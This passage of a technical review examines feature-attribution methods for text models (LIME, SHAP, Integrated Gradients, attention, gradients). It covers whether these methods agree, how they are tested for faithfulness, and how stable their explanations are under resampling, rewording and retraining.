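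The main advantage of the new method is speed. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it makes up for its 20,000 training runs after 20 prompts, but they assume that LIME needs 1,000 runs per prompt. At ContextCite's 32 runs per prompt, it would take 625 prompts. The linear surrogate therefore still requires less computation for occasional use where token probabilities are available.

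## Do the methods agree with one another, or with a known answer?

The methods give different numbers for "not" and "bad" in the toy review "The plot is not bad". The gradient and leave-one-out give (3, 2), Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP give (1, 0), and LIME at its default bandwidth approaches (1.62, 0.62). All of these results are calculated correctly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods each find the linear model that best matches the network on some set of altered inputs, but under different settings.

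### One formula, many neighbourhoods

Let f be the network, x₀ the input and ξ a random change to it. The explanation is the linear model g that minimises

E[ loss(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where E is the average over the random changes. The distribution of altered inputs is called the neighbourhood. The methods differ in their neighbourhoods and in whether g has to match the network's outputs or its slopes.

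| Method | Altered inputs | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Deletions, weighted towards nearly complete texts | Outputs |
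| Kernel SHAP | Deletions with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | One word singled out at a time | Outputs |

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, and the mean of the network's slopes is the single slope closest to them in average squared distance. If the slopes are taken at copies of the input with normal noise added, their mean is SmoothGrad. If they are taken at scaled copies of the input, multiplying their mean by the input gives Integrated Gradients.

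C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous inputs. It adds normal noise to the input and fits an unweighted linear regression to the outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that it has the same expected result as SmoothGrad:

SmoothGrad = C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Take f(a) = a² at the point 1, with noise of variance σ². The gradient is 2a, which averages 2. The regression slope is cov(a, a²)/σ² = 2σ²/σ², which is also 2. So a gradient method and a surrogate method can estimate the same quantity. The result doesn't cover LIME for text, because LIME for text deletes whole words instead of adding noise.

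Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that a linear model can achieve over all inputs. Every linear explanation then has an error of at least d on some input, and so in any neighbourhood that includes that input. In the toy model d is 1, because every linear model misses at least one of the four scores by at least one point. Asking for the best explanation is therefore futile unless a neighbourhood is specified.

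On this view, the methods should agree on a linear model, except that some return a weight and others return the weight multiplied by its input. They should disagree more as the network becomes less linear, and methods with similar neighbourhoods should give similar results. Han and colleagues found two such groups in a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 numerical features. SmoothGrad resembled the plain gradient, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input resembled one another. This larger group did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. Pham and colleagues found the same bias in deletion tests for text.

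Han and colleagues' recommendations only partly cover text. They recommend deletion methods for features that are either on or off, which suits questions about whether a word is present. They found that none of the eight methods suits features with many discrete values, such as when someone asks what the model would have done with a different word.

### Where gradients and LIME part

For a small transformer, the difference can be written down exactly. Lopardo and colleagues derived LIME's coefficients, as well as the gradient, for their classifier with one layer of attention. With a single attention head, the model's score f is the sum of αc over all the tokens, where α is a token's attention weight and c is the score the model would give if that token had all the attention. Their formulas then reduce to

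gradient times input = αc + α(c − f)m

LIME ≈ 1.5 × (αc − α₀c₀)

m measures how well the token matches the attention head's query, and the head computes α from it. The product α₀c₀ is the placeholder's contribution when LIME replaces the word with it. The LIME formula is an approximation for long texts without repeated words, but it also matched LIME's actual output on ordinary reviews.

Both methods include αc, the token's direct contribution. Gradient times input adds the effect of a small change in the token's vector on how the head distributes its attention, while LIME subtracts the placeholder's contribution. The two can have opposite signs when a token adds to the score but draws attention away from tokens that would add more. For example, if α = 0.2, c = 1, f = 2, m = 3 and α₀c₀ = 0.05, gradient times input is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, while LIME gives about 0.23.

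The formula also shows that LIME gives a word a weight near zero if the placeholder contributes about as much as the word did. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of placeholder, just as an Integrated Gradients explanation depends on the baseline.

### How much they disagree in practice

Researchers often compare two attributions with Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

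*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five methods on five datasets, using 500 texts from each. It applied them to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and to a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. The average τ between methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

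The table shows some of the results for film reviews. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate Shapley values, using Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |
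| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Attention, Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Different neighbourhoods can't explain all of this. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to estimate the same values, so a τ of 0.11 suggests that at least one of them is a poor estimate for DistilBERT. Other results do fit the theory. For the BiLSTM, agreement was much lower on sentence-pair tasks, where the answer depends on how words in one sentence relate to words in the other.

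Kendall's τ probably exaggerates the disagreement, though. Most words in a text have little influence, and τ counts their order as heavily as the order of the words that matter. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows a sentence for which the heat maps look much alike, with nearly every method highlighting "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01.

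Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) looked only at the top five to ten features of an explanation. The paper therefore defines feature agreement as the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, with stricter versions that also require the same order or the same sign. Of the 25 interviewed, 21 had often met disagreement between explanations in their work. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86 percent of the responses either used an arbitrary rule to resolve a disagreement, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve it.

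Which methods disagree most varies too much to give a rule of thumb. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports that for text summarisation, attention and DeepLIFT agreed fairly well (Spearman correlation 0.64), while attention and LIME hardly agreed (0.10). *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) ranked ten pairs of methods by how much they disagreed on each of 20 news classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. The rankings were similar but far from identical across classifiers, and no pair disagreed most on all the datasets and measures.

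### The dispute over attention

Disagreement between methods was a large part of the argument over whether attention weights explain a prediction. As Lopardo and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that faithful attention weights should correlate with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that replacing the weights should change the prediction. They found that neither held and concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that changing the attention weights of a trained network breaks it, because the rest of the network was trained with the old ones. They instead trained whole networks to use alternative weights, and argued that attention could be an explanation without being the only one.

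The results of Neely and colleagues undermine the correlation test. On DistilBERT, attention had an average τ of 0.17 with the other methods, while those methods averaged only 0.11 with one another. By that standard attention would be the best method, though all of them score poorly. Neely and colleagues sensibly advise against using agreement to judge an explanation. Their 2022 paper suggests checking explanations against human intuition instead, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A better reason to distrust raw attention weights is that they don't reflect anything the network does afterwards.

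### Planting the answer

If agreement can't show which method is right, researchers can build a model for which they already know part of the answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022) by inserting artificial tokens that determined the label into the training texts. They checked that the trained classifier followed these tokens, so a faithful method should rank them at the top. A single token determines the label in the simplest version, while in harder versions the label depends on a token's context or on the order of two tokens.

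Some of the most popular methods, in common configurations, did poorly even on simple shortcuts. For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient worked remarkably well, although researchers had often dismissed it as too simple. The norm has no sign, but that doesn't matter here because the test only measures how well a method identifies the important tokens. The results were different for recurrent networks, so a method that works on one kind of model may not work on another.

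Tests that use a planted shortcut give the most direct evidence of faithfulness available for text, because the right answer is known from how the model was built, not from human opinion. But a planted shortcut is unusually strong and concentrated. A method that finds one decisive token may still do badly when a prediction depends on a dozen weak clues, as many ordinary predictions probably do.

### Searching for the best words

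For ordinary models, researchers still rely mostly on deletion tests. The obvious way to score well on these tests is to try many sets of words and keep the best. Hase and colleagues compared this search with the usual methods, typically allowing each 1,000 passes through the network per explanation.

Their random search tries random sets of words and returns the one with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets and makes small changes to each, keeping a change only if it improves the score. The table gives results in percentage points for BERT on SNLI and on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages.

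| Method | Sufficiency, SNLI | Sufficiency, BoolQ | Comprehensiveness, SNLI | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 12.0 | 55.7 | 29.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 2.2 | 82.2 | 52.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | −0.6 | 87.4 | 55.8 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | −1.2 | 88.0 | 72.8 |

A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, the best of the methods that score individual words, did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons but often did better on comprehensiveness.

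Random search uses the test score to choose among the sets of words it tries, while LIME is fitted to something else without using that score, so this result doesn't mean that LIME is worse than guessing. Someone who wants the few words that best preserve a prediction is better off searching for them directly. Whether those words faithfully explain the prediction depends on the test, because a search will also pick words that score well only through a flaw in the test.

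When Hase and colleagues also trained the models on texts with missing words, to make such texts familiar, comprehensiveness under random search fell by up to 24 points. The earlier high scores had come partly from the models' erratic responses to incomplete texts. They also compared ways of hiding words by removing random words and measuring the loss of accuracy, with 10 trained models per condition. Using a mask token, or blocking attention to the hidden words, reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, setting the word vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did.

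### Are deletion tests sound for models that write text?

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and similar classifiers. Current language models are mostly decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it, and many have no mask token. Researchers often test attributions for these models with soft deletion, which sets each token's vector to zero with a probability that depends on the token's attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that the usual version of this test is unfair.

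Suppose each token has an attribution s between 0 and 1. The test for sufficiency, Soft-NS, keeps each token with probability s. Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this deletion, and D₀ the distance when every vector is zero. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

A high score means that the remaining tokens preserve the prediction. But a method that gives high numbers to all the tokens keeps more of the text, so it scores well whether or not it ranks the tokens correctly. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, higher than every established method in the comparison. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089, and attention kept 17 and scored 0.052.

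Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's attributions to the power that makes their average equal a set value π. For example, taking the square roots of attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average from 0.45 to 0.6 and preserves their order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the researchers repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95.

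After the correction, random attributions came last on average for sufficiency, as they should. But for comprehensiveness with Llama 3.1 70B, they averaged 0.377, ahead of DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Most methods beat random attributions only when π was above about 0.5, so they had little success at picking out a small set of decisive words. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the top words are in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task.

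The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models. But on one of the two smaller models, this lead depends on BoolQ, where scores reached 2.4 while nearly all other scores were below 1. Without BoolQ, attention and a method that zeroes out tokens one at a time would have had higher averages than Grad-ELLM. A score above 1 means that deleting some of the text changed the prediction more than deleting all of it, so such a score is hard to interpret as a measure of importance.

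The correction therefore removes one bias, but the model still receives a broken input. It also casts doubt on earlier results from the uncorrected test, including the large lead on Soft-NC that Pramanik and colleagues reported for HETA. Part of that lead could come from differences in how many tokens each method perturbed. For a decoder-only model, a deletion score is of little use unless it is compared with the scores of random attributions that remove the same amount of text.

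### What an attribution cannot reveal

Better tests wouldn't remove every limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim study what a person can infer about a model from an attribution alone. They assume that the method satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do, and that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

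The person has to decide whether the model has some property near the input, such as whether its output rises when one feature increases. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the property when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any way of reading the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

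In the worst case, the attribution is no better than a guess. Someone who ignored it and said "yes" 70 percent of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit.

The three models below show why. In each, n and b stand for the presence of "not" and "bad". All three score "The plot is not bad" as 1 and "The plot is" as 0.

| Model's score | Attributions for "not" and "bad" | Effect of deleting "bad" |
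|---|---|---|
| −n − 2b + 4nb | 1, 0 | Falls by 2 |
| n | 1, 0 | No change |
| 3n + 2b − 4nb | 1, 0 | Rises by 2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions for all three, so nobody could tell from the attributions what deleting "bad" would do.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are usually uninformative about the networks people train. Someone who knew that the model had no interactions could rule out the first and third rows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that gradients and counterfactual explanations are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but that explanations become informative under assumptions about the model's simplicity or robustness. However, people mainly want explanations of models that they can't safely assume are simple or robust.

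The theorem also doesn't limit direct testing. To see what happens without "bad", one can delete the word and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete question and evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, an approach that also made the searches of Hase and colleagues effective.

### Do the explanations help people?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helps people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal tested this in a 2020 paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, with classifiers for text and tabular data. In one test, people predicted the model's outputs before and after studying examples with explanations. They saw no explanations while making the predictions, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. In another test, people saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input,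 with or without an explanation of the original output.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's behaviour on tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it did so on text. A method that compares the input with similar examples helped people predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, so a user's satisfaction with a heat map is poor evidence that they understand the model.

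## How stable is an explanation when the model stays the same?

Explanations can differ even when they come from the same method and the same model. If the method samples at random, as LIME does, a second run on the same text gives different numbers, an effect called explainer randomness. This difference is sampling error, because the model and the text are unchanged. The explanation can also change when someone rewords the text slightly, even though the prediction stays the same. In that case, the model has a new input and may really have processed it differently.

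### Sampling error in LIME

LIME fits its linear model to a random sample of shortened texts. In the earlier example, the linear model gave "not" a coefficient of 1 and "bad" a coefficient of 0 when it was fitted to all four versions of "The plot is not bad" that keep or drop "not" and "bad", weighted equally. If LIME instead draws n samples at random from these four versions, each coefficient varies around these values with a standard deviation of about 2/√n, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples. It is about 0.28 for 50 samples, 0.09 for 500 and 0.03 for 5,000.

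The coefficients vary only because of the +4 interaction. If the toy model were linear, the surrogate could match every sample exactly, and almost any set of samples would give the same coefficients. LIME's coefficients vary because the surrogate fits the model imperfectly, so a large variation between runs also suggests that the fit is poor.

Using more samples does not make every part of a LIME explanation stable. The coefficient of "bad" converges to exactly 0, so it is positive in about half of the runs and negative in the other half, however many samples LIME uses. Two words with nearly equal coefficients also keep switching ranks between runs until the error is smaller than the gap between the coefficients.

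### A guarantee that needs 10⁹⁵ samples

Mardaoui and Garreau calculated a number of samples that is always enough to bring LIME's coefficients close to their limit. For a model that outputs a probability, it is

n = 1.2 × 10¹⁰ × d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words, ν is the bandwidth, ε is the largest acceptable error, and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, 10/ν² is 160, and exp(160) is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a review with 29 distinct words, an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent certainty would take nearly 5 × 10⁹⁵ samples. At LIME's default of 5,000, the theorem guarantees nothing.

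Far fewer samples may be enough. The exponential arises because the proof covers the case where every sample has the smallest possible weight, that of a text with all its words removed. At the default bandwidth this weight is exp(−8), or about 0.0003, whereas the average weight is about 0.5.

When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with the default settings, the coefficients clustered near the values their theory predicts. With only 50 samples, they varied widely. The predictions were as accurate for a review with 52 distinct words as for one with 29, and Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the theorem exaggerates the effect of length too. Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.05 spread the results out, partly because most samples then have very little weight. At that bandwidth, 5,000 samples hold about as much information as 800 equally weighted ones, compared with about 3,200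 at the default bandwidth.

These tests used small decision trees and linear models. A neural network usually has more interactions, so the surrogate should fit it less well and the coefficients should vary more.

### How often the top words change

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on the transformer models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They compared explanations based on the default 5,000 samples with those based on 1,000 to 7,000. The average similarity was 82 percent for messages of about 11 words and 84 percent for symptom descriptions of about 29 words, but only 71.5 percent for film reviews of about 230 words. For the film reviews, small changes in the number of samples made a large difference when that number was below about 4,000. Longer texts need more samples because LIME has more coefficients to estimate.

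This experiment varied both the seed and the number of samples, and the researchers say they have not determined the source of the instability. Sampling error seems the likely cause, since LIME's limit hardly depends on the number of samples. But the averages include explanations based on as few as 1,000 samples, so they probably overstate the variation at the default sample size.

When Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unchanged film reviews with 4,500 samples, about 83 percent of the top five words stayed in the top five. The rest dropped out by chance, which matters because many practitioners look only at the top few features.

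### Separate seeds for the model and the explainer

A program that trains a model and then explains it can use random numbers at both stages. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each stage its own seed. To measure explainer randomness, they explained each case five times with the same trained model but different explainer seeds. To measure training randomness, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. They compared every pair of explanations for the same case. They used tables of credit, income and diabetes data with 8 to 16 features, not texts.

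SHAP has to fill in a value for each absent feature, and in these experiments it drew the values from a background of 100 training examples. Changing the explainer seed changed the background. In one example, a model rejected a loan application with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest, while another run on the same model ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

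How unstable SHAP appeared depended on the measure. Hwang and colleagues counted how often two explanations differed by more than a threshold based on random attributions or rankings. When they measured the distance between the two sets of attribution scores, the share of pairs that did so rounded to 0 percent. When they compared the top three features, it ranged from 24 to 49 percent for one transformer across the four datasets. On a set of 45,000 credit records, even the top feature differed in 43 percent of pairs.

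Both results can be right, because a tiny change in attributions is enough to reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal. But the thresholds also exaggerate the contrast. For the credit records, which have ten features, the formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, while the average distance between an explanation based on 100 random examples and one based on all the training data was at most 0.01. A threshold so far above the usual variation could hardly have detected any instability.

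On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 cases each, rerunning SHAP changed them more. This may be because training runs on a small dataset produce models that differ more from one another. Some models were exceptions, and explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

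These proportions probably do not carry over to text. Three of the datasets had at most ten features, so SHAP could run every combination of present and absent features, and its random variation came from sampling the background. A text explainer that uses a fixed mask token for absent words has no background to sample, but it has to sample the combinations, because even a short paragraph has too many to run them all. The two-seed procedure would work just as well for text.

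### Can the variation be removed?

The simplest remedy is to use more samples, but this takes time. One configuration in the SHAP experiments took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once. Very short texts don't require sampling. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 possible shortened versions, fewer than LIME's default number of samples, so a program could run the model on all of them and eliminate the sampling error.

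Another option is to report the uncertainty. BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each attribution a credible interval, a range that probably contains the value that unlimited samples would give. In the toy example with 500 samples, a 95 percent interval for "bad" would extend about 0.18 on either side of the estimate and would usually include 0, so the user would know not to trust the sign. Hwang and colleagues point out that the evaluation of this approach did not address disagreement between rankings.

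Credible intervals also leave out uncertainty about settings. In the toy review, the coefficient of "bad" can be positive at the default bandwidth and negative at a very large one. With enough samples, the interval around either value would be narrow enough to exclude the other, and the user could not tell from it that the sign depends on the bandwidth.

Deterministic methods, such as leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients with a fixed number of steps, don't use sampling, so they give the same result on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. But they measure different things from LIME, so a user who switches to one of them only to get repeatable numbers may no longer be measuring what they cared about.

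The SHAP experiments show the same trade-off within one method. When the background consisted of typical values from clusters of the training data, the runs agreed much more closely. On the credit records, however, 78 to 90 percent of these explanations differed from the full-data explanation by more than the top-three threshold. For a decision tree, the figure was 89 percent, compared with 6 percent for a random background. The clustered background changes what the SHAP values measure, so most of the stable explanations did not measure the same thing as the full-data explanation.

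### Rewording the text

To test stability under rewording, researchers replace words with near-synonyms, keep only the versions for which the model predicts the same class, and compare the explanations. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) searched for the rewordings that changed the explanation most and picked others at random for comparison. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after rewording for sentences from film reviews, with negative correlations counted as 0.

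| Method and model | Up to 10% of words, random | Up to 10%, searched | 40–50% of words, random | 40–50%, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients, robust BERT | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LIME, DistilBERT | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| LIME, RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
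| LIME, robust BERT | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The random rewordings are closer to what an ordinary user would encounter, while the searched ones approximate the worst case. "Robust BERT" was trained on adversarial examples to make its predictions harder to change. Its Integrated Gradients explanations were still the least stable of the three, so robust predictions do not ensure stable explanations.

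Burger and colleagues object to two features of this experiment. First, it used only 500 samples for LIME, so some of the change was probably sampling error. This does not affect the results for Integrated Gradients, which does not sample. Second, it allowed replacements of the words that mattered most to the prediction. This affects both methods, because an explanation has to change if its top word is no longer in the text. Ivankay and colleagues ran related tests on gradient-based explanations in 2022, but Burger and colleagues consider that setting unrealistic because it requires access to the model's internals.

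In their own tests, Burger and colleagues left the top-ranked words in place and replaced at most 10 percent of the others, or three words in a short text. They also reran LIME on the unchanged text for comparison. The table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers.

| Texts | Top words compared | Unchanged text | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
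|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |

For the two longer kinds of text, random replacements changed the explanation little more than rerunning LIME did. Even with the search, sampling error could account for more than half of the words lost from the explanation. The short messages are different, probably because three words are more than a quarter of an 11-word message.

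Some individual changes were still large. In one description of a skin rash and joint pain, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh without changing the predicted disease. The top words also moved further than in reruns. For film reviews with DistilBERT, the measure of change in rank rose from 4.9 to 10.4.

### How similar are two rankings?

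Suppose that one explanation ranks the words of the toy review as "not", "bad", "plot", "is", "the", and another ranks them as "the", "not", "bad", "plot", "is". One word has moved from last place to first, and the others have kept their order. The similarity of these lists depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Words in both lists, divided by words in either | 1.00 |
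| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | Overlap of the top one, top two and so on | 0.81 |
| Spearman's footrule | Total number of places the words moved | 0.33 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | The same, with more weight on the top | 0.32 |
| Matching positions | Places where both lists have the same word | 0.00 |

Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the overlaps at each depth:

RBO = (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹ Aₖ + pᵈ A_d

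where Aₖ is the share of the top k words that the two lists have in common, and k runs from 1 to the length of the list, d. The smaller p is, the more the first few places count.

Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, showed how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn, and the similarity between the LIME explanations before and after the change ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine measures. They then searched for rewordings that would lower the similarity below a fixed threshold. For short messages and a threshold of 0.6, the search succeeded for 5 percent of texts with one measure and for all of them with three others. The percentage of cases in which LIME is reported to be unstable therefore means little without the measure and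 the threshold.

The 2024 study found Kendall's τ far too sensitive, because it registered LIME's own sampling error as instability. But the study's formula counts the positions at which the lists differ, as in the last row of the table. Kendall's τ normally compares the order of pairs of words, and would be 0.2 for the two toy lists. The criticism therefore applies to the study's version and is not a reason to reject the usual one. Burger and colleagues recommend rank-biased overlap as a reasonable compromise, although the user has to choose p.

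Most of these measures also treat a synonym as a different word. If "puked" replaces "vomit" in the text and takes its place in the ranking, the explanation means almost the same thing, but the measures count one word as lost and another as new. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) gives partial credit for synonyms and reports large increases in measured similarity. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) adds that this takes almost no extra computation, since most of the time goes to generating the explanations. Partial credit seems sensible for tests that replace words, because a word that is no longer in the text cannot appear in its explanation.

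Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the fewest word replacements that would change an explanation enough to pass a threshold. Sometimes one was enough. Changing "really sick" to "truly sick" in a list of symptoms lowered the rank-biased overlap to 0.49, with p = 0.5. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because at that setting a score of 0.49 is possible only if the top two words traded places and the rest of the ranking stayed almost the same. If the two words had nearly equal coefficients, rerunning LIME on the original text could have had the same effect.

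### When the explanation ought to change

A stability test assumes that the explanation should stay the same, which is not always true. The toy model gives "The plot is bad" a score of −2 because of "bad", and "The plot is not good" a score of −1 because of "not". The reviews mean much the same, and the model classifies both as negative, but the correct explanations have no important word in common. A method that highlighted the same part of both reviews would be stable, but its explanation of at least one of them would be wrong.

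Real models can also change their computation without changing the predicted class. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, DistilBERT classified "a sometimes tedious film" as negative with 98 percent confidence. After three word replacements, it still classified the resulting text, "a occasionally exasperating flick", as negative, but with only 57 percent confidence. By completeness, at least some of the Integrated Gradients attributions had to change. Falling confidence can't explain all of the instability, because RoBERTa's explanations also changed after four replacements while its average confidence stayed at 98 percent.

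The rewording itself can also be at fault. Burger and Walter describe a patient with a rash on the "back, elbows, and knees". Their search changed "knees" to "hips", which passed the automatic checks on meaning but describes a different symptom. A doctor or a model might reasonably give the two descriptions different weight.

Integrated Gradients does not sample, so a changed explanation always comes from the change in the text. But the method multiplies the average slopes by the difference between the word's vector and the baseline, so replacing a word can change its attribution even if the slopes stay the same. The slopes may also differ only at points along the path that correspond to no real text, and such a change matters little to someone studying ordinary sentences. Because LIME samples, the first step is to rerun the explanation several times on both texts. If the explanations differ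 no more between the texts than between reruns, there is no reason to think that the rewording caused the difference.

If the difference is larger, a direct test can help find the reason. In the skin rash example, someone could delete "joint" from both versions of the text and compare how much the model's confidence drops. A much smaller drop in the reworded version would suggest that the model relied less on the word there, which would justify the lower rank. Similar drops would suggest that the problem lies with LIME. Even an explanation that passes every stability test may be unfaithful, since people can build models that yield misleading explanations.

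## How much does the explanation change when the model is retrained?

Suppose that "superb" and "wonderful" always occur together in a set of film reviews. One classifier trained on these reviews could rely only on "superb" and another only on "wonderful", and both would be equally accurate on similar reviews. For "a superb, wonderful film", a faithful attribution would give all the weight to "superb" for the first classifier and to "wonderful" for the second. If the classifiers differed only in their random seed, the explanation would depend on that seed, even if the attribution method involved no sampling.

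To find out how often retraining changes an explanation, researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds and explain each version's predictions on the same texts.

### Ten seeds

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) ran what they believed was the first study of how the random seed affects explanations. They trained recurrent networks and convolutional networks, which detect patterns in short runs of words, and gave both an attention layer. The texts included film reviews, news stories, hospital records and tweets about drug side effects. For each dataset they trained ten models that differed only in the seed, and they repeated some of the attention tests with 100 models.

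They compared three kinds of explanation: attention weights, gradients and LIME. Attention weights add up to 1, and so do the gradients once each is divided by their total size, so both can be compared by relative entropy:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares that token i receives under two models. H is 0 if the shares are identical. If one model gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, H is 0.6 × log 7 = 1.17. Relative entropy has no upper limit, so it is hard to say what counts as a large value.

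The second measure, Jaccard distance, is easier to interpret. It compares the sets of tokens that two explanations rank in their top 20 percent, and equals 1 minus the number of shared tokens divided by the number of different tokens in the two sets combined. If two sets of ten tokens share five, they contain 15 different tokens, so their distance is 1 − 5/15 = 67 percent, even though half of each set is also in the other.

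On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important tokens differed between seeds. If these figures are Jaccard distances, then 25 to 43 percent of one model's top tokens were missing from the other's. Two random selections of 20 percent of the tokens would have a Jaccard distance of about 89 percent, so the explanations had a good deal in common. In a more extreme example, two convolutional networks classified a text correctly with high confidence but gave their highest attention weights to completely different words. Attention was especially unstable on the records of diabetes patients, which average 1,858 tokens, and much more stable on single sentences from film reviews.

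Attention weights and gradients involve no sampling, so any differences in them came from the models. The LIME results also include LIME's own sampling error. Madhyastha and Jain compared all the models they trained, not just equally accurate ones. On the tweets, the accuracy of the convolutional networks had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points, so some of the differences in explanations may come from differences in accuracy.

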